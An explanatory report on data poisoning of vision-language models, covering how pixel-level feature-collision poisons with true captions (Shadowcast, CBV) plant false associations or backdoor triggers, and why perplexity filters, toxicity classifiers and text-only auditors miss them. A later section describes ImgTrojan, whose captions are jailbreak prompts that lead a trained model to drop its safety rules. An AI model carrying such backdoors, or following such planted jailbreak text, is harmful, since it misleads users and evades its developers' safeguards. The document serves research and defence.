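# Why Text Filters Cannot Detect Training-Data Poisons Hidden in Image Pixels

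## Background: image–text training data and the places a poison can sit

In a data-poisoning attack, someone who controls a small share of a machine-learning model's training examples uses them to change what the trained model does. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, are exposed to this attack because their developers gather examples from web crawls, public datasets and third parties. Each example pairs an image with text, and an attacker can alter either. In one family of attacks, the attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice and pairs the image with a correct description. A filter that reads only the description finds no error, but training on the example still teaches the model something false.

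### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, its features, usually one list for each small patch of the picture. A connector (papers also call it a projector, an adapter or a merger) converts those lists into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then receives the converted patches in one sequence with the words of the question and writes an answer. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put this into a formula:

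$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer; $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the connector, $f$ the language model, and $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ the question in the language model's numerical form. The image reaches the language model only through $E(x)$, so if two photographs have nearly the same features, the language model gets nearly the same input, however different they look to a person. The parts can differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues used a connector of 50 million parameters to join an encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion.

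Visual instruction tuning is the stage of training that teaches such a model to follow requests about pictures. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *Visual Instruction Tuning* with LLaVA, an open VLM that many poisoning experiments use. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 image–text pairs, and then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of requests and responses. In both stages, training raised the probability of the recorded response, given the image and the request. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, meaning that its parameters did not change.

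A frozen encoder helps an attacker who has a public copy of it, because the attacker can compute before training starts roughly what features an altered image will have, although resizing and augmentation in the victim's pipeline can change them somewhat. If training also updates the encoder, those features may drift. In *Shadowcast*, one of the first poisoning attacks on VLMs, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) described freezing the encoder as typical of visual instruction tuning, but practice now varies. Lee and colleagues write that most current VLMs are made by updating the encoder and language model together. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a general recipe in which developers freeze the encoder while fitting the connector, then update every part during instruction tuning. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL's developers also trained the connector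 alone first, then unfroze everything for the later stages of pre-training.

Some VLMs are still trained with a frozen image encoder. Those in *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, follow the LLaVA recipe and keep it frozen in both training stages. Freezing the encoder does not seem to reduce accuracy much. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compares average scores on six benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-8B. When training went in stages, the model averaged 68.63% with the encoder frozen throughout and 68.42% with it trainable throughout. When all the data was merged into one stage, the averages were 66.88% frozen and 67.74% trainable. So a frozen encoder is a common case, especially when someone adapts a ready-made model to a modest dataset, but a result that depends on it may not hold for a model whose developers trained every part.

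### One training example

Liu and colleagues give an example of what such a dataset contains. The image is a photograph of three people packing luggage into a black car in an underground car park. The instruction is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" and the response begins "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)". The example also pairs the photograph with a detailed description and with a question about what difficulty the people face.

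A simpler way to make examples is to use an existing caption as the response, as Liu and colleagues did for their first stage. For the car-park photograph, the complete example consists of the image, an instruction to describe it briefly, and the response "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV."

GPT-4 wrote the longer responses for LLaVA from captions and the coordinates of boxes around objects, without access to the photographs. The text therefore does not depend on the exact pixels, and someone could later replace a photograph with a slightly altered copy without changing a word.

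### What the attacker controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. For a VLM, the adversary may control the image, the instruction, the response or all of them. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, consider an attacker who adds a pattern to the image or the instruction and pairs it with a malicious response. One way to gain this control is to publish a dataset and wait for others to download it.

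NIST distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs from targeted poisoning and backdoors. Developers usually catch the first kind by monitoring ordinary performance metrics. Targeted poisoning and backdoors are harder to notice because the model still works normally on almost all inputs.

In targeted poisoning, the model behaves wrongly on ordinary inputs of the attacker's choosing. Xu and colleagues wanted a model to describe users' genuine photographs of a car's check-engine light as photographs of a low-fuel light. The attacker wants the model to misread the original concept (the check-engine light) as the destination concept (the low-fuel light). NIST defines targeted poisoning in terms of a small number of targeted samples, whereas Xu and colleagues targeted every new image of a concept, which is closer to what NIST calls subpopulation poisoning.

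A backdoor needs a trigger, a pattern that the attacker adds to the input when the model is in use. The model answers correctly unless the trigger is present, in which case it gives the attacker's answer. In an example from *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the model writes "dog" where the picture shows people. The trigger can be a small patch in a corner or, as in *CBV*, a faint pattern over the whole picture. The attack may need few poisoned examples. Xun and colleagues cite an earlier backdoor, VL-Trojan, that produced the attacker's response more than 99% of the time with 0.5% of the training examples poisoned.

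These are laboratory attacks. The real incidents NIST describes involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service. NIST considers poisoning difficult outside the laboratory because the attacker needs some control over the training process.

### Two meanings of "clean-label"

The word "label" comes from image classification, where each training image carries the name of a class. In a VLM's training data, the text paired with each image serves as its label. A dirty-label poison is an example whose text visibly does not match its image, such as an unaltered photograph of a check-engine light with a caption about low fuel. A clean-label poison has text that is true of what a person sees in the image.

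Researchers disagree about whether accurate text is enough to make a poison clean-label. Xu and colleagues treat it as enough, and they wrote new text for their poisons. They had a VLM caption an unaltered picture of the destination concept, then had the language model GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the caption to name the concept plainly. The resulting text matches the picture, but the attacker composed it. Guo and colleagues require a clean-label poison to keep exactly the label of the clean example, so the attacker may change only the image. In their comparison of earlier attacks, they therefore mark Shadowcast, Xu and colleagues' attack, as *not* clean-label, because it changes the text and cannot attack a given set of image–text pairs through the images alone. NIST's definition is close to theirs. It says the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels, as when someone submits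 a malicious file to a service whose antivirus signatures then classify it.

The two usages describe attackers with different access. One attacker contributes new examples and can word them freely, while the other alters images whose annotations someone else has already fixed. A defender who kept the original annotation file could compare it with the current one to find new or rewritten text, but would find nothing if only the images had changed. From here on, "clean-label" has the wider sense of Xu and colleagues, and "unchanged-text" describes a clean-label poison that keeps the original annotation word for word. Shadowcast is therefore clean-label but not unchanged-text, and CBV is both.

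The table applies the terms to the warning lights, with invented examples.

| Kind of poison | What a person sees | Pixels | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Check-engine light | Untouched | A caption about a low-fuel light |
| Clean-label, with new text | Low-fuel light | Slightly altered | A new caption that stresses the low-fuel light |
| Unchanged-text | Low-fuel light | Slightly altered | The caption that the picture already had |

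### Measuring a filter and an attack

Suppose a dataset holds 3,500 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones. (Xu and colleagues used a clean set of that size and report success with as few as 50 poisons; the filter and its results here are made up.) A filter removes 45 of the poisons and 175 of the clean examples. Its recall, the share of poisoned examples that it removes, is 45/50, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean examples that it removes, is 175/3,500, or 5%. Even at these rates, only 45 of the 220 discarded examples, about one in five, were poisoned, because the dataset contains far more clean examples than poisoned ones.

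The developer then trains a model on the remaining data and tests it on 200 new photographs of check-engine lights. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted. If the model calls 30 of the photographs low-fuel lights, the rate is 30/200, or 15%. That rate means little without the same test on a model trained on clean data, because that model may sometimes confuse the two lights too.

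A filter with high recall does not guarantee a low attack success rate, because the poisons it misses may be enough for the attack to succeed. The filter in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removed 91.33% of the poisons from an attack named ToxicTextCLIP, but after training on the filtered data the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% without a filter. In a separate control, removing every poison lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

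### What a screening method reads

Li and colleagues note that defences differ in when they intervene and what information they use. For poisons in pixels, the first question is what information a defence uses, because no method can respond to a difference that is missing from its input.

A text-side filter examines only the text of an example, here the instruction and the response. It may be a toxicity classifier, a language model prompted to audit the text for anything suspicious, or a perplexity score, which measures how improbable the wording is under a language model. Even a highly capable auditor is a text-side filter if it doesn't receive the image.

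An agreement check tests whether an image and its text match. The simplest version compares their features from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to place matching images and captions close together. A more elaborate version has a VLM answer questions about the image and compares the answers with the text. Such checks are well suited to catching dirty-label poisons, in which the text doesn't match the image. A clean-label poison looks correctly paired to a person, so whether the check catches it depends on how the check's own encoder responds to the altered pixels.

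Some image-only methods check the pixels for traces of tampering. Others compress or regenerate every picture to try to destroy any alteration without detecting it first.

A corpus-level check evaluates an example by its relations to the rest of the dataset. TraceGuard, for instance, checks whether examples with similar images also have similar texts. It also counts how often a phrase recurs across the dataset. This count uses only text, but it is still a corpus-level check because the result for one example depends on all the others. A filter that scores captions one at a time cannot detect a phrase repeated across them.

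The remaining methods involve training the model. Li and colleagues' method, BYE, fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and then groups the examples by how the model's attention spreads over image and text. Xun and colleagues change the training itself so that the model learns a trigger less easily, which protects the model but does not identify the poisoned examples. A developer using BYE has to train on possibly poisoned data before learning which examples to remove, whereas TraceGuard needs only ready-made encoders and finishes before training begins.

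## How an altered image with a true caption teaches a false association

In the warning-light poisons that Xu and colleagues made with Shadowcast, a person sees no sign of the check-engine light in either the picture or the caption. The check-engine light is represented only in the features that the vision encoder computes from the altered pixels.

### Building a poison

The attacker collects ordinary photographs of both concepts and pairs them at random. In each pair, $x_d$ shows the destination concept (the low-fuel light) and $x_o$ shows the original concept (the check-engine light). The attacker alters $x_d$, using $x_o$ as the target, and only the altered image, $x_p$, goes into the training data.

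The caption describes the unaltered photograph $x_d$. The attacker has a language model rewrite the first draft because an accurate caption may still be of little use for the attack. For example, Xu and colleagues note that a VLM may describe a photograph of a nutritious meal dish by dish without mentioning health. If the attacker wants the poisoned model to call junk food healthy, the caption has to mention healthy food and preferably say why it is healthy, such as its protein and vitamins.

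At this point the attacker has a harmless training example, an untouched photograph with a true caption. This is the poison's clean twin. The poison has the same caption, word for word, and differs from its twin only in the pixels. To choose those pixels, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x_p} \|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p - x_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $F$ is the vision encoder, written $E$ in the formula for a VLM's answer. The attacker minimizes the left-hand side, which is the distance between the features of the altered picture and those of the check-engine photograph. The condition on the right keeps the altered picture close to the low-fuel photograph. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, so $\epsilon$ limits how much each value can change but not how many values change.

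Xu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8/255. A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. This limit lets each number change by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 could end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The shapes, colours and dashboard symbol look the same, and any visible trace would be a faint grain.

It is less certain whether a person would notice that grain. Xu and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but the people in their human evaluation rated the poisoned models' answers, not the pictures. Guo and colleagues show poisoned pictures from Shadowcast and two older attacks side by side and point to visible noise, especially in the background. But they ran these attacks at a "perturbation rate" of 0.1. If that is the same kind of limit, it allows changes of about 25 levels out of 255, about three times the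 eight levels that Shadowcast's own setting allows, so their comparison does not show how visible a change of eight levels is.

Such small changes can move a picture's features far because there are many of them and the attacker picks the direction of each. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels holds 338,688 values. Suppose a feature were a weighted sum of those values, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. Random changes of 8 levels up or down would mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 5. If the attacker instead raised every value with a positive weight by 8 levels and lowered every value with a negative weight by 8, the sum would shift by about 2,700. A real encoder is not a weighted sum, but an attacker with a copy of it can still calculate which way to change each value.

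This technique, called feature collision, is older than VLMs. Xu and colleagues credit it to earlier clean-label attacks on image classifiers, including *Poison Frogs!* by Shafahi and colleagues (2018). In those attacks, each image was labeled only with a class name. An attacker targeting a VLM can attach several sentences that are all true of the picture and all stress the destination concept.

### One training step on a poison and on its clean twin

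A two-feature model shows how training on a true caption can produce a false association. Suppose a photograph of a low-fuel light has the features (0, 1) and a photograph of a check-engine light has the features (1, 0). The attacker alters the low-fuel photograph so that its features become (0.9, 0.1), close to those of the check-engine light.

In place of the language model, take a linear scorer with two weights, $w$. It gives the answer "low-fuel light" a score $w \cdot f$, where $f$ is the picture's features, and converts the score into a probability $p$ with the logistic function. Both weights start at zero, so $p$ is 0.5 for every picture. Training on a picture with a low-fuel caption raises the probability of that answer. With step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent on the usual loss, $-\log p$, changes the weights by

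$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-p)\,f$$

The score that the model gives to some other picture, with features $g$, then changes by

$$\Delta s = \eta\,(1-p)\,(f \cdot g)$$

A training step raises the score of the caption's answer on another picture in proportion to $f \cdot g$, the overlap between the two pictures' features. With a step size of 1, a step on the poison raises the low-fuel score of a check-engine photograph by 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.45. A step on the clean twin changes it by 0.5 × (0 × 1 + 1 × 0) = 0. The table adds a dirty-label poison for comparison.

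| Training picture, with a low-fuel caption in every case | Features | Change in the low-fuel score of check-engine photographs | Change in the low-fuel score of low-fuel photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched low-fuel photograph (clean twin) | (0, 1) | 0 | +0.50 |
| Altered low-fuel photograph (poison) | (0.9, 0.1) | +0.45 | +0.05 |
| Untouched check-engine photograph (dirty-label poison) | (1, 0) | +0.50 | 0 |

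One training step on the poison raises the probability that the scorer labels a check-engine light as a low-fuel light from 50% to about 61%. The score changes nine-tenths as much as it does with the dirty-label example. The poison strengthens the true association it appears to teach, between low-fuel photographs and the low-fuel caption, only a tenth as much as its clean twin does.

Correct examples counteract the poison. From the same starting weights, training on one correctly captioned check-engine photograph would lower the wrong answer's score on such photographs by 0.5, slightly more than one poison raises it. A real model has many possible answers instead of two, but any probability it gives to "check engine" is still unavailable to "low fuel". This suggests that a handful of poisons should do the most damage where the rest of the training data has few pictures of the original concept,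 even if the dataset as a whole is large.

A VLM has billions of weights and writes whole sentences, so the numbers will not carry over, but the product of two factors still applies. Li and colleagues derive that, for any linear layer inside a model, the similarity between two examples' weight updates equals the similarity between the layer's inputs multiplied by the similarity between the error signals at its output. Two examples that train the model towards the same words will tend to have similar error signals. If their pictures also have similar features, training on one has much the same effect as training on the other.

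The attacker wants the error to extend to photographs that nobody has taken yet. Feature collision makes this possible because different photographs of a check-engine light tend to have similar features. The attacker also targets many different check-engine photographs, so that together the poisons cover more of the region of feature space where a new one is likely to fall.

### What Shadowcast achieved

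Xu and colleagues tested the attack mainly on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They fine-tuned it for one pass over 3,500 clean images paired with detailed descriptions, plus 5 to 200 poisons, and kept the vision encoder frozen. In the main experiments, the attacker needed a copy of that encoder but no other part of the model.

Two of their four tasks replace one name with another, so that the model should mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden or the check-engine light for the low-fuel light. The other two, which the paper calls persuasion attacks, replace a judgement, so that the model should describe junk food as healthy and nutritious or children playing video games as doing something good for their physical health. For each task, the researchers held out 200 photographs of the original concept to test the trained model.

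On the naming tasks, an answer counted as a success only if it named the destination concept and not the original one. With 30 poisons, less than 1% of the number of clean examples, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With about 50 or more (1.4%), it succeeded more than 95% of the time on the politicians and more than 80% on the warning lights.

Success on the persuasion tasks is harder to judge, since an answer can praise a food without using the word "healthy". Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to check whether each answer agreed with the destination concept, and its results matched human evaluators' judgments 99% of the time on 270 answers per task. People also found the poisoned models' answers coherent and mostly relevant to the picture, though relevance dropped slightly for junk food. On the video-game task, a model trained only on clean data already described the games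 as good for physical health for about half of the test photographs, so only the rise above that level can be attributed to the attack.

The damage was narrow. On two standard tests of visual question answering, VizWiz and GQA, the poisoned models scored about as well as a model trained on clean data. The misreadings also persisted across three different wordings of the question for each task, none of which had appeared in training.

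The attack was less successful overall when Xu and colleagues made the poisons without the victim's encoder. They used two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose vision encoders differ from LLaVA-1.5's, and then trained LLaVA-1.5 on the poisons. Success rates still rose with the number of poisons in every case except the junk-food task with poisons from MiniGPT-v2. The attack thus depends partly on how similar the two encoders are, because two photographs with nearly the same representation in one encoder may have less similar representations in another.

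Xu and colleagues describe their poisons as undetectable by human inspection, but they did not test any method of filtering the training data, and they list defences as future work. They did test whether the attack survives image compression and random cropping, which change every image without identifying the poisoned ones. Their results therefore show that the poisons work once they are in the training set, but not how many would get past a given filter.

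Li and colleagues later reproduced Shadowcast to test their own filter and measured a similar success rate of 97.2% without any defence. They also made weaker versions by reducing how strongly each poison tied the original concept to the destination concept, while keeping the number of poisons the same. The attack succeeded 10% of the time at a fifth of full strength and 55% of the time at just over half strength. Since the number of poisons did not change, the difference must come from what each poison contains, as expected from the account of feature collision.

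None of these experiments shows how the attack scales. Xu and colleagues always used the same 3,500 clean examples, so their data cannot separate the effect of the number of poisons (50) from the effect of their share of the data (1.4%). If the share matters, an attacker would need about 2,250 poisons to have the same effect on a dataset of 158,000 examples, the size used in LLaVA's second training stage. Far fewer might be enough if the effect depends instead on the number of competing pictures of the concept, as in the two-feature model.

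### CBV, which leaves the annotations alone

Shadowcast captions stress one concept, and a defender might try to detect that emphasis. CBV, an attack by Guo and colleagues that leaves the text unchanged, works without it.

The attacker computes CBV's trigger, a faint pattern, once and can add it to any picture. The trigger pushes a picture's features away from those of its correct caption. To poison a clean training image, the attacker adds the trigger to a separate picture and then alters the training image so that its features approach those of the triggered picture, rather than simply pasting the trigger onto the training image. This is feature collision again, with a different target. Suppose the training image shows a dog and has a caption about a dog, but its altered features resemble those of a triggered photograph of people. Training then teaches the model to associate the word "dog"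 with triggered photographs of people, although the caption is correct.

Guo and colleagues alter images differently from Shadowcast. They use a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step, and steer it towards the features they want. The model redraws only the part of the picture that matters most for recognising the subject. They set no strict limit on how much a pixel may change, because the result has to look natural, not nearly match the original. On a standard index of structural similarity, where identical pictures score 1, the poisons averaged 0.71 against their originals. A person who sees only the poisoned picture may therefore notice nothing wrong, but someone who also has the original could find many differences.

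Guo and colleagues report the success rates below for the people-to-dog backdoor when 5% of the training examples are poisoned. They made the poisons with CLIP and without access to any of the four victim models.

| Victim model | Captioning | Visual question answering |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL 7B | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 87.7% | 85.6% |

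Six other pairs of concepts, such as apple and swan, gave similar figures on LLaVA-1.5. The attack needs more poison than Shadowcast, succeeding about 60% of the time at a 2% poison rate and close to 80% at 4%. It also lowers ordinary performance more, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on untriggered questions fell from 78.2% to 74.9%. Guo and colleagues chose a 5% poison rate as a compromise because higher rates did further harm.

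Keeping the annotations fixed appears to make an attack much harder. Guo and colleagues also tried five older clean-label attacks, designed for image or video classifiers, and none succeeded more than 15% of the time on captioning. They argue that a caption depends on much more of a picture's content than a class name does, and that these methods fail to carry that content into the altered image. Shadowcast, which is allowed to write its own text, reached 56–58% in the same comparison. That is well below its published results, but the original attack has no trigger, so Guo and colleagues were testing it on a different task. They also chose the settings for all the competing methods, so the ranking is more informative than the exact gaps.

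### Two measurements of CBV that do not agree

Li and colleagues tested their filter on 19 attack configurations, including CBV. Before any filtering, they measured a success rate of 4.4% for CBV, whereas Guo and colleagues had reported 84% or more.

The paper does not explain the gap. Its appendices say only that CBV's success without a defence "is already low". They also say that the team followed the original papers' settings, including the poison rates, and verified that the attacks worked on undefended models before testing any defence. It is hard to see how an attack that succeeds 4.4% of the time passed that check. Li and colleagues say explicitly that CorruptEncoder, another attack that failed to take hold, serves only as a control, but they do not say this about CBV.

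If Li and colleagues kept to the original poisoning rate, too little poison does not seem to explain their CBV result. A general fault in their VLM training is also unlikely, because Shadowcast reached 97.2% in their tests. One possible cause is the training data. Li and colleagues list CBV as a multitask attack on a captioning dataset and a question-answering dataset together, while Guo and colleagues report the two tasks separately. A backdoor that works when a model trains on one task may fail when it trains on both. The choice of victim model or scoring method could also matter. Li and colleagues give a single figure for CBV, while the original paper gives eight.

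In the original measurements, Guo and colleagues count a success whenever the target word appears in the answer. Their tables leave the entry for a clean model blank, so they don't show how often an unpoisoned model would write "dog" when the trigger distorts its view of a picture. The tables also differ slightly from each other. For the same captioning-quality score of 121.08, one lists a success rate of 85.77% and another lists 84.27%. That difference is too small to explain a gap of 80 points.

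The dispute makes no difference to a text-side filter, because a CBV poison keeps its original annotation whether or not the attack works. It does affect how worried a developer should be. Both papers agree that a poison with a true but newly written caption can mislead a VLM. The figures for a poison with untouched annotations come from the attack's own designers, and the one outside measurement here contradicts them. A rerun would probably show where the difference arises if it named the victim model, trained on each task separately as well as on both together, and tested a clean model on the same triggered pictures.

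## What perplexity filters, toxicity classifiers and language-model auditors read

Most text filters come from work on text-only language models. Each returns a score or a verdict for an example, and the developer chooses the cut-off for removal.

### Perplexity filters

A language model assigns each word a probability, given the words before it. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which may be parts of words.) The perplexity of a text with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

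$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Suppose the words of a four-word caption have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty per word equals that of a choice among four equally likely words. If an attacker inserts the string "zx", with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 30.

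The simplest filter ranks all the examples by perplexity and removes those with the highest. ONION, a defence against backdoors in text, looks for individual words that don't fit. In *MSDT*'s (2022) description, ONION uses the language model GPT-2 to compute a sentence's perplexity with and without a given word. The word's suspicion score is the drop in perplexity when it is removed, about 26 for "zx" in the paper's example. ONION deletes words that score above a threshold, which may be anywhere from −100 to 0. Another variant, in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), compares the perplexity of two chunks of the same text, because a poisoned passage may be fluent in one place and incoherent in another. This variant takes its cut-offs from percentiles of a reference set.

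Perplexity filters work well on text that nobody would write. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested them on Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in endless pages of randomly generated prose. After the HTML tags were removed, a filter based on the small language model DistilGPT2 let through 1.2% of the pages in one version. When the tags were left in, 68.1% passed, because tags are highly predictable and lower a page's perplexity.

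Perplexity filtering is much weaker when harmless text is also unusual. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes a ranking of film-review data by GPT-2 perplexity. The 622 examples with the highest perplexity, about 9% of the data, contained 18 of the 50 poisons. A random sample of that size would contain four or five, but most of the poisons still ranked below many harmless reviews with elaborate sentences.

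### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is usually a language model fine-tuned on comments that people labelled as toxic or harmless. It gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1, and the developer might remove texts that score above 0.8. The score depends on what the labellers counted as toxic. Perspective API, a service that scores comments, defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

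Zhang and colleagues gave this definition to a language model and had it label Reddit posts from their titles and text, without any attached images. They compared its labels with human labels for 766 posts. The model missed 24 of the 112 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654, for a recall of 79% and a false positive rate of 5%. Ten of the posts it missed used sarcasm or mild derision. Thirteen of the posts it wrongly flagged criticised AI products or companies in profane or strong language.

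A toxicity classifier can catch a poisoned example that is itself abusive, and related classifiers look for dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons. Neither is meant to check facts, so a false but inoffensive caption, such as one that calls a check-engine light a low-fuel light, can pass both.

### Language-model auditors

An auditor is a general-purpose language model prompted to judge whether an example looks wrong. It can return a verdict, a rating or an explanation, and it can look for anything a developer can describe. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a version of the language model Gemma 2 9B as a security auditor to search emails for hidden text that might mislead a classifier. It flagged 242 emails, about 4% of the Enron corpus of company emails. The study treats these as informal or oddly formatted messages rather than deliberate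 attacks, so they were false alarms.

The cut-off can be very strict. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1-mini rate each example three times for how much it showed a liking for a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, and discarded every example with even one rating above zero.

To audit a VLM's training data, a developer might prompt a language model with "Here is an instruction and a response from a dataset. Is anything wrong with them?", followed by the words "Describe this image briefly" and a caption. The dataset file may mark the picture's position with a placeholder or give its file name, but neither contains any pixels. If the developer also sent the picture, this would be an agreement check.

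Auditors also make mistakes about text they have in full. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find a list of defects, such as false facts and broken logic, in 322 documents. The models' agreement with human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human annotators scored 0.92 among themselves on a similar measure. The models did worst on defects that a reader notices only after reading the whole document.

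### One caption through all three filters

In Shadowcast's Trump-to-Biden task, the poison is a slightly altered photograph of Biden with a caption that correctly names him. Suppose the instruction is "Describe this image briefly" and the response is the first caption in the table below. The other rows change the caption to show what each filter responds to. The reactions are predictions based on how the filters work, not measurements.

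| Response | Perplexity filter | Toxicity classifier | Auditor without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden speaks at a lectern in front of two American flags. | Low score | Low score | Nothing to flag |
| Joe Biden zx speaks at a lectern in front of two American flags. | High score | Low score | Probably flags the stray string |
| That idiot Joe Biden speaks at a lectern in front of two American flags. | Somewhat higher score | High score | Probably flags the insult |
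| Joe Biden, the president of France, speaks at a lectern. | Somewhat higher score | Low score | Probably flags the false title |
| Donald Trump speaks at a lectern in front of two American flags. | Low score | Low score | Nothing to flag |

If the photograph shows Biden, the last caption is false and the pair is a dirty-label poison. All three filters would still pass it, because both men have given many speeches at lecterns, so the caption is plausible for either. These filters can therefore miss a poison even when nobody has altered the pixels.

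A true caption can also get a bad score. If the speaker were a little-known mayor with a rare surname, the name alone would raise the perplexity. An auditor might flag a claim it could not confirm, such as the place or date of the speech. These false positives would be equally likely for poisoned and clean pictures of the mayor.

### Jailbreak prompts in place of captions

Text filters have far more evidence to examine when the attacker puts the malicious content in the response. *ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) did this by replacing the captions of ordinary photographs with jailbreak prompts, texts that persuade a chat model to ignore its safety rules. One of the two prompts, AntiGPT, instructs the model to play the opposite of its usual self. The photographs were unaltered, so these are dirty-label poisons.

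After training, the attacker shows the model one of the poisoned photographs and asks for a description. The model answers with the jailbreak prompt, which stays in the conversation when the attacker then asks a harmful question. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 9,198 images and used ChatGPT to judge its answers. The model gave harmful answers 8.8% of the time when trained on clean captions, 60.0% when one image had the AntiGPT jailbreak prompt as its caption, and 83.5% when 92 images did. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the rates were 80.0% for one image and 44.6% for 92, so the exact rates are uncertain.

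A language-model auditor should detect these poisons easily. In Tao and colleagues' printed example, the instruction is to describe the image in detail, but the response is an order to rewrite a "hypothetical response" from a character's point of view. This is clearly not an image description, even to a reader who can't see the image. Perplexity filters and toxicity classifiers might do less well, since the order is in ordinary English and contains no insult.

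Tao and colleagues tested one text-side measure of toxicity, the score from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. They did not test a perplexity filter or an auditor on the training data. The table gives the range of reward-model scores for each kind of text.

| Training text | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean caption | −2.55 | 7.73 |
| "Hypothetical response" prompt, then the caption | −2.96 | 1.54 |
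| AntiGPT prompt, then the caption | −4.10 | 0.11 |

Because the ranges overlap, Tao and colleagues conclude that current models might not detect every poison. That is true if the cut-off must keep every clean caption. But removing every caption that scores 0.11 or less would catch all the AntiGPT poisons. Tao and colleagues do not report how many clean captions this would also remove. If it is only a handful, the filter would work well.

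A bigger weakness of the test is that the texts they scored consisted of the jailbreak prompt followed by the original caption, whereas the successful attack used the prompt alone. In a separate experiment, adding the caption after the AntiGPT prompt cut the success rate from 83.5% to 17.1%, below the 21.6% for simply asking the original LLaVA the harmful questions. So they tested the filter on a version of the attack that barely works, and the effective version has no harmless caption to dilute its score. Their CLIP agreement check, which 78.07% of the poisons passed, used the same combined texts.

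Tao and colleagues also calculate that a filter with a 99% chance of catching each of 100 poisons will miss at least one 63.4% of the time, and one may be enough. The calculation assumes the misses are independent. In the standard attack, every poison contains the same prompt, so a filter would give them all the same score and, with a fixed cut-off, would catch all of them or none.

### Poisons written in fluent text

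An attacker who does alter the text can make it read well. An early demonstration for instruction tuning was AutoPoison, introduced in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023). The attacker asks GPT-3.5-turbo to answer an ordinary question and include the word "McDonald's", then keeps the answer and discards the request to mention the brand. A model trained on enough of these answers starts to mention McDonald's unprompted. Under the language model Vicuna-7B, average perplexity was 3.90 for the clean responses, 4.86 for the AutoPoison responses, and 7.38 for clean responses with "at McDonald's" inserted at random places. In a second attack, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote excuses for not answering harmless questions, and their perplexity was 3.68, below that of the clean data.

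Poisoned captions can also be more predictable than clean ones. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked the training of CLIP itself by pairing a photograph of one thing with captions describing another, such as a boat with captions about a hare. They chose captions whose background details suited the false subject, then used a text generator to produce variations. With 35 such captions per target image in a dataset of a million pairs, the attack succeeded on 95.83% of the targets.

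The poisoned captions had an average perplexity of 409, against 755 for the original web captions, which are often repetitive and ungrammatical. Judging by these averages, a filter that removes the least predictable captions would discard a larger share of the clean ones than of the poisons. Yao and colleagues do not give the spread of the scores or name the model that produced them. Both averages are around a hundred times the AutoPoison figures, so a developer would have to set a new cut-off for each dataset and scoring model.

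Yao and colleagues also ran ONION on a backdoor version of the attack, and it detected about 3.2% of the poisons. The trigger was the sentence "Please return high-quality results", which has no odd word for ONION to find. ONION should be much better at detecting their second version, which used "zx" as the trigger, but they report no result for it.

Developers clean web text with many filters besides perplexity, so an attack that passes a perplexity filter might fail another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three published attacks. They ran each poisoned text and its clean original through individual filters and complete cleaning pipelines, including those behind the public datasets FineWeb and C4. The survival rates of poisoned and clean texts never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

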